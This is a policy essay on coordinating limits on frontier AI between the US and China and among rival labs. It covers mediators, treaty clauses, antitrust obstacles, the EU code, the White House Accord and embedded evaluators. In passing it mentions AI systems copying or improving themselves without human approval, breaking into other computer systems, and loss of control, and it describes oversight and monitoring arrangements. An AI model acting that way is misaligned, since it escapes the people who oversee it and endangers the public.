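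**China** sounds keener on rules, but it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. Because it is behind, it could gain from a pause that held back American labs while its own chip industry improved, so American officials would have reason to doubt that its support for limits came from concern about safety.

The size of the American lead is also disputed. Scher and colleagues and Finke use estimates of six or seven months. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American and Chinese chatbots were 39 points apart on a scale based on users' preferences, meaning the higher-rated one would win only about 55% of direct comparisons. But users comparing chatbot answers cannot judge how well a model hacks computers or conducts AI research, and the ranking excludes unreleased models.

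A shrinking lead could push the United States to compete harder now or to seek an agreement. In Fearon's model of a shift in power, a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to contest the prize early. Tighter chip controls are a mild version of that choice. Such a state could also try to preserve its advantage through an agreement, but a rival that expected better terms in a year would have little reason to sign.

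**Chip controls** are the most obvious thing to trade, but the two governments have left them out of the talks. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said before the September summit that they were not on the agenda. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that China can buy with a licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China wants to build its own. If he is right, offering more H200s would win few concessions from China. The United States would have to offer better chips, which are the ones it least wants China to have.

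**Distillation**, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the mistrust. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, but its officials still came to New York twelve days later. If distillation works well, American labs pay for advances that Chinese labs can partly copy, so China would lose one source of progress in a joint slowdown. Distillation would also be hard to cover in a limit on training, because a distilled model can reach a given level of ability with less computation.

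The two governments therefore look ready to exchange warnings but not to limit what they build. Signs of a change would include American officials putting chip controls on the agenda, China naming an official to answer the incident channel, both governments publishing the same text, or either leader saying that the race is too dangerous even for the country that is ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

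### The case for talking directly

The two leaders have met three times in 2026, and their economic officials talk regularly. The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far came from direct talks, as did the main Soviet-American arms agreements. By Fey and Ramsay's theorem, a mediator who only carried messages between them would add nothing.

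Direct talks also limit how many people learn a secret. A government might tell its rival about a dangerous incident at a leading lab but would hesitate to tell a third country as well.

But the current channel depends heavily on Trump and Xi, and one of them will eventually leave office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the new working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Past channels have failed when the two countries needed them. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

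A mediator cannot make Chinese officials answer the phone, but it could continue technical work when the leaders quarrel.

### Five possible mediators

The table rates five candidates on the four things that a mediator needs.

| Candidate | Access | Independent information | Leverage | Reason to be believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | Good in Beijing, poor in Washington | A scientific panel that reviews published research | Very little, since both countries have a veto in the Security Council | Weak in Washington, which opposes global AI governance |
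| Singapore | Good in both | Its AI safety institute can test models | Little | It depends on good relations with both |
| Switzerland | Good; it hosted the 2024 talks | Little about frontier labs | Little | Neutrality, which is not enough if it only wants agreement |
| A Gulf state, such as Qatar or the United Arab Emirates | Good with Trump, reasonable with Xi | Some, from building data centres | Money and energy for AI | It profits from more computing, so a warning to slow down would cost it something |
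| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Mostly experts and officials below the top | What participants tell it | None | A reputation for discretion |

The UN is the least suitable option for talks between the United States and China, because they disagree about its role. China wants it to be the main channel for global AI governance but is also willing to talk to the United States separately (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules on AI.

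Singapore is probably the best candidate for technical work. It could run the same safety tests on American and Chinese models and publish the results, which would give it information that neither government had supplied. It could not, however, press either country to accept a limit. Switzerland could provide a meeting place, but the two governments already host each other and have little need for one.

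A Gulf state would be most convincing if it argued against its own interest. The United Arab Emirates is building enormous data centres with American chips, so Washington might take it seriously if it called for a cap on training. Neither side should give much weight to an Emirati argument that a cap is unnecessary.

Pakistan comes closest to Kydd's description of a mediator who could convince China that the United States will keep racing if there is no deal. It is a close partner of China, and its army chief can call Trump. In 1971 it carried messages between the United States and China and helped Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, visit Beijing in secret. But the United States and China had no diplomatic relations then, and Pakistan knows little about frontier AI that they do not already know.

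### What unofficial talks have produced

In Track II talks, nobody speaks for a government, so experts and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private organisation in Geneva that mediates armed conflicts, brought Chinese, American and other experts together for about two years to write a code of conduct for military AI. It published their draft in 2021. The code is voluntary, and neither government has adopted it. Experts from both countries were able to work on a single text, but they did not have to defend the result to military leaders or AI labs.

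The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run talks on AI and national security since 2019. Participants wrote a shared glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. This is useful because the two governments have not yet published the same name for the technology they are discussing, and an inspector could not check a limit on training runs if its English and Chinese texts defined the term differently. The talks also covered the military uses of AI for several years before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. The talks may have helped the governments reach that statement, but it was easy enough that they might have done so anyway.

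Scientists have gone further than either group. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They did not specify how to test for most of these abilities.

Yuyuan Tantian describes organisations that shuttle between the two countries and says the chances of cooperation have improved in recent months. It also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could build trust and try out rules before the federal government was ready. California has most of the leading American labs, so its rules would matter. However, it cannot lift chip controls or sign a treaty, and those are what China would want in return.

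### A draft treaty as a single text

Scher and colleagues have already written a fairly complete treaty, which they proposed in November 2025. It would set compute thresholds, limit research, and move chip clusters more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100s to monitored sites. The move has to come early, because a training limit would have little effect until inspectors can find and monitor the chips.

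Neither government would sign this draft as it stands. A mediator could use it as Roger Fisher recommended, by asking each side what is wrong with it. The objections and revisions below are inferences from the two governments' stated positions.

| Clause | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection | Possible revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new training above 10^24 FLOP | It throws away the advantage of having more chips | American labs keep the stronger models they have already trained | Start near the size of the largest current runs and lower the cap on a schedule |
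| Monitoring of all but the smallest clusters | It burdens universities and companies that do no frontier work | It reveals how many advanced chips China has, and how it got them | Start with sites that hold several thousand chips |
| Limits on research | The government would be restricting what scientists may study and publish | Foreign inspectors would question Chinese researchers | Postpone until both sides can define the banned research |
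| An international body to run the agreement | It looks like global governance | China would want a body in which American allies did not outnumber it | A joint commission of the two governments, as under SALT I |
| Pressure on countries that stay out | It might have to punish its own allies and customers | It resembles the exclusive groups that China opposes | Begin by restricting chip sales to them |

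The last Chinese objection already has some basis in policy. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not form closed groups in this field (Sina's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026)). China might view a group it helped to lead differently.

Each side could reasonably think that the training cap favours the other. About a thousand modern chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so China could easily reach the cap, and the United States' much larger stock of chips would give it no advantage in training. But American labs could keep using existing models trained with far more computation, and their extra chips would let them run more copies. It would help a mediator to know which of these effects worried each government more.

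A cap near the size of the largest current training runs would resemble the SALT I freeze on missile launchers, and it would be much easier to sign than a lower one. It would reduce the danger very little at first, and Scher and colleagues would think it far too high, but it would let inspectors start work before the limits became painful.

### When the limits should loosen or end

Finke's 2026 paper on limiting frontier AI considers when the limits should loosen or end. Drafters should not postpone this question, though they easily could, because a government's willingness to join an agreement depends partly on how it can leave.

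A fixed end date is the simplest term. Neither country would give up advanced AI permanently, which might help an American president accept the agreement. But both would prepare for the last day by stockpiling chips and planning the next model. If each expected the other to rush to build more advanced AI as soon as the agreement ended, each would be tempted to start before then.

The limits could instead end when developers have shown that they can control more capable systems. This condition would fit the purpose of the agreement better, but somebody would have to judge the evidence. China would probably refuse to rely on American evaluators, and the United States would refuse any rule that required Chinese consent before its labs could resume. If both had to agree, either could keep the limits in place to hold the other back.

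**A right to withdraw** is hard to avoid in an agreement between great powers, so the length of notice matters. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after a long pause the United States could train a new frontier model in four months and China in nine. If the United States must wait five months after giving notice, while China may start at once, both finish nine months after the notice. With one month's notice, the United States finishes four months ahead. China would therefore want a long notice period, but the United States would want a short one in case it discovered that China was cheating. The drafters could let a proven violation cancel the waiting period, but the two governments would then argue about whether a violation had been proven.

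A fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), then after two years a lab limited to 10^24 FLOP could build a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep capability constant, the cap would by then have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty therefore has to include a rule for years when the parties cannot agree on a new cap. If the old cap stays in force, whichever side wants more capable models can simply refuse to negotiate. An automatic cut would put the burden of seeking agreement on that side, as the automatic second cut in the Montreal Protocol did. The United States would probably resist such a cut while it led in algorithms.

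### From incident notice to limits

The two governments could start with the incident channel, since they have already agreed to create it. They would need to name the officials who answer it, agree on a few cases that require a warning and practise using it regularly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that this requires only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the governments would use the channel well and notes that the plan leaves out companies. That is a serious gap, because a government can't report an incident that a lab has hidden from it.

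The two countries could then agree on **common safety tests**. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, as Abiri points out, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's wish to share testing practice suggests some common ground. Sharing tests for hacking or weapons skills would teach a rival how to find those skills, so experts could begin with tests for loss of control, which neither country wants.

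Each government could then tell the other where its large data centres are and give notice of the biggest training runs. Sceptics would object that a government could lie in these notices without penalty, and that accurate information would give an enemy a list of targets. Satellites already show many of the sites, so the extra danger may be modest.

Inspections of a few data centres would be a much bigger step, and China would want something in return. The United States could allow it to buy better chips for inspected sites only. American critics would object that this gives computing power to a rival that might expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Selling the chips in small batches and withholding spare parts would limit the loss but not eliminate it. China would object that inspectors learn too much, a concern that better monitoring devices might partly address.

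The two countries could rely on a cap only at that point. By then they would have some experience of each other's honesty, but the cap would be the first step at which cheating could give one of them a decisive lead.

The main objection to this sequence is that it would be too slow. The two governments took four months to move from discussing a dialogue in May 2026 to agreeing on one. If the five steps took 3, 6, 6, 12 and 12 months (invented figures), the governments would reach the cap after more than three years, which could be several times as long as the American lead. By then, limits designed for today's models would be badly out of date.

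The two countries could save time by working on several steps at once. Engineers could build and test monitoring devices while diplomats were still arguing about incidents, and experts could keep a draft treaty up to date before either government was willing to negotiate it. This preparation would be particularly useful if a frightening incident suddenly made both sides want limits, much as the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the test ban. But relying on such an incident is dangerous, because it might be too severe to recover from, or each government might blame the other and race harder.

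## Applying the techniques to competing AI labs

Labs within one country can get around the commitment problem in a way that great powers can't, because their government can fine a company that breaks an agreement or order it to stop training a model. Nobody has that power over the United States or China. But competition law forbids some agreements between rival companies, and a lab's investors or staff may leave if they dislike what its leaders have signed.

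### Fines, shareholders and staff

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €400 million by secretly using a new model during a compulsory wait, and that inspectors would catch it 40% of the time. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so if the Commission imposed it whenever the lab was caught, cheating would cost the lab €600 million on average, and it would do better to comply. If the lab could instead gain a lasting lead worth €10 billion, even the largest fine would be too small to deter it.

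The regulator would then need the power to block the model itself. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too.

A lab's leaders can also lose control of their own side. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within a week. A chief executive who signed a strict limit might face a similar threat, since researchers who wanted to keep building could move to a lab that had not signed.

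### When slowing down together is illegal

Competitors who agree to delay a better product usually harm their customers, and competition authorities have punished them for it. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. Labs that agreed to postpone their next models would be trying to prevent harm, but their agreement would have much the same form.

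American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A Lawfare article proposes that Congress create safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announce that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. These steps would probably protect shared tests and incident reports.

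A joint pause is harder to defend, because its purpose is to restrict output. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous, which is roughly what labs would have to argue. A pause would also do badly on the question that the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies in 2026 was central, which is whether a collaboration is likely to make consumers worse off, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

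These doubts matter even if no court ever hears a case. Lawfare quotes one leading lab as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", but its lawyers might still advise it not to ask a competitor whether it would do the same.

The labs can most safely avoid the obstacle by asking a government to impose the limit on all of them. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, and a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

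### The European code as a single text

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, is the closest AI companies have come to negotiating over a single text. The AI Act gives developers broad duties, with extra ones for the most capable models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in that group. The code explains how developers can meet these duties.

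The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly a thousand companies, campaign groups and experts took part. They could criticise the text but not insert their own wording. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July, about two months late.

Objections led to both looser and stricter requirements in the code. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Companies complained that the code went beyond the Act, and the March draft moved discrimination to an optional list. Rights groups then protested. The final text requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but it names only four risks that all of them must assess: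 help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The chairs kept a general requirement for outside evaluators, which some companies had resisted, but added exceptions. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. Campaigners also complained that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, much as delegations have complained about small meetings in the climate and plastics talks.

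OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

The process of drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI worked largely because a company that refused to sign the code still had to obey the AI Act. Meta refused, and it must now persuade the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Tibor Tóth had no comparable law to rely on when the United States rejected his protocol on biological weapons, because a government that refused the protocol took on no new duties.

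The drafters let companies sign chapters separately, which gave up one advantage of a single text. A concession on copyright could no longer persuade a company to accept a safety rule, because the company could sign the copyright chapter without the safety chapter.

### From Seoul to the White House Accord

Governments have also brokered promises that are not legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, with no penalty for those that didn't. Each company agreed to name risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below thresholds it set itself. Four more companies joined later. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published such policies by 2025.

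The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about how a company should supervise itself. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and try to prevent it from breaking into other computer systems.
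- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the two-page text morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and they agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's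 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The task force and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These deadlines will show whether a company has an auditor but won't reveal whether the auditor found anything. Like a Paris climate plan, the accord relies mostly on companies being compared with one another and embarrassed if they fall short. It also doesn't limit how capable models can be or how fast they are developed, so a company could satisfy all four layers without slowing down.

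The White House is not a mediator in the strict sense, because it can threaten to regulate. Its task force took a firmer tone about accidents in October, when it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which may reassure companies worried about antitrust. But the task force can't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing under antitrust law.

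Secrecy limits how much the government's reviews of frontier models can build trust between labs. A lab that can't see the rules can't tell whether the government is holding a competitor to the same standard. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials conduct these reviews.

The accord acknowledges that its measures might eventually become law. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are one possible draft. They include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and the power to block models. But a competitor wrote them, and Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would favour it.

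Many companies would like federal rules to replace state ones, so that is an obvious concession to offer in return for strict limits. Amodei rejects most of this trade. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's proposals may be good safety rules, but they leave a broker with less to offer a reluctant lab.

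### Which of the labs' own steps are informative?

A lab's action gives rivals evidence of its intentions only if a lab that planned to race would lose too much by taking it. Most of what labs and their staff did in 2026 gives weak evidence or none.

By September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July. The letter describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down, so signers gave up little.

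The letter still helped create common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly for this reason. Before July, a researcher at one lab might have privately favoured coordination without knowing how many people at other labs agreed.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented. The endorsements alone don't show that the labs intended to slow down, because a lab that meant to keep racing could easily have endorsed the idea too.

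Anthropic took a more concrete step by delaying its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 engineers and researchers to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. According to ABC News, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

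Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei expects smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, to recover part of the lost time. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait after every new AI model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

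The critics mostly want a bigger step. The mathematician Olle Häggström (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) wants the labs to stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

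| Step | What it costs the lab | Would a lab planning to race take it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff sign the open letter | Almost nothing | Yes |
| The chief executive endorses a slowdown | Some embarrassment if the lab later speeds up | Yes |
| Six-week training delay | Perhaps two or three days of progress | Possibly, to win goodwill or milder rules |
| Moving over 100 staff to safety work | Slower research while they stay there | Less likely, but rivals can't see how long they stay |
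| 14-day wait after every new model | A few weeks in all | Less likely, if outsiders can check it |
| Evaluators who may publish | Exposure of weaknesses and broken promises | Least likely |

The timing gives rivals another reason for doubt. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, after releasing its newest models on 9 November and raising $81 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November. A suspicious competitor could conclude that Anthropic stopped when it had little to lose. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have moved the price.

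The delay could become better evidence if Anthropic extends it. Amodei has said that the company will do so if safety work is not far enough along by January. Extending the delay while a competitor released a stronger model would be a much greater sacrifice than the original six weeks.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Rivals have little reason to trust a lab's promise to wait 14 days unless somebody can check that it is waiting. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but may require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask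 them to delay publication.

These evaluators see far more than any arms inspector has seen in a rival's laboratory. One of them, METR, has published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. Competitors would normally have to guess this. Such a finding might persuade other labs that they all need a limit, or it might lead them to speed up their own work.

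But inspectors under an arms treaty answer to all its members, while an embedded evaluator works where the lab has invited it. The political scientist David Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly address this objection by making access compulsory and giving the government power to act.

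Redaction is a subtler problem, because a lab with good reasons to hide its methods could also withhold the date and size of a training run, which its rivals need to know. Delays can do similar damage. If a lab broke a 14-day wait and then held up the evaluator's report for 30 days, competitors would learn of the breach only after the lab had used its advantage.

Labs could solve much of this by agreeing in advance on a few questions whose answers nobody may redact or delay, such as whether a lab used the new model for capabilities research during the wait or started a training run above the agreed size. A "yes" or "no" from METR would reveal almost nothing about methods. Coe and Vaynman thought an outside inspector could provide this kind of limited report, and it is easier to arrange between American companies than between rival militaries.

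Amodei also wants to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities, but evaluators would find it much harder to give a yes-or-no answer on that. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research. Inspectors could at least measure that, although they would have to separate research from customer work running on the same chips.

### Who could play Tolba's part?

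Tolba helped European chemical companies learn how close their American rivals were to substitutes for CFCs. For AI labs, useful secrets to share would include how soon each lab expects to automate its own research, which safety methods have failed, and how long it would be willing to wait if the others waited too.

This last piece of information could be enough to start an agreement. In an invented example, five labs each tell a go-between in confidence how many other labs must wait for it to wait too. Lab A needs one other, labs B and C need two each, lab D needs all four, and lab E refuses in any case. If no lab knows the others' answers, none of them waits. The go-between can see that A, B and C would wait together, and can announce this without revealing what D and E said. If C falsely demanded four others, B would drop out, and then so would A. C would lose an arrangement that it preferred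 to none, so it has a reason to be honest.

Labs may need a go-between more than governments do. Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes that the parties can talk directly, and competition law makes that risky for companies. But the go-between can be penalised too. In 2009 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for organising meetings of a chemical cartel, although it sold no chemicals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. A private mediator who carried plans between labs would therefore want a government's explicit permission.

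METR has the best information, since it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR has no leverage, and if it carried messages between the labs, each might fear that its secrets would reach the other. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in a stronger legal position. It leads evaluations of early models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center could collect the labs' conditions, have METR check the facts, and pass a proposal to the White House task force, which has the power to press the companies. This would split Tolba's job between three bodies, but none of them seems able to do the whole job alone.

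### Including Chinese labs

A Chinese lab is unlikely to trust any of these American bodies. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, and a Chinese company would be very reluctant to show its unreleased models to the US Commerce Department.

Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments before. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and two more Chinese developers joined later, though none of the three was among the twelve companies in METR's count. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Parallel commitments are easier to arrange than a joint text. An American and a Chinese evaluator could each ask their own country's developers the same short list of questions and publish the answers on the same day, but each side would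 still rely on the other country's evaluator.

Outsiders can already test many Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights. Testing shows what a model can do after release, but not how much computation went into it or whether the lab is running a stronger one internally.

American labs could accept a modest wait even if Chinese labs did not. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is usually six to twelve months at most. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese labs did not slow down at all, that delay would use up about 30% to 80% of the lead. A longer slowdown would require Chinese labs to accept a matching limit. American companies cannot negotiate that themselves, because China would want chip controls relaxed, and the US government sets those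 controls.
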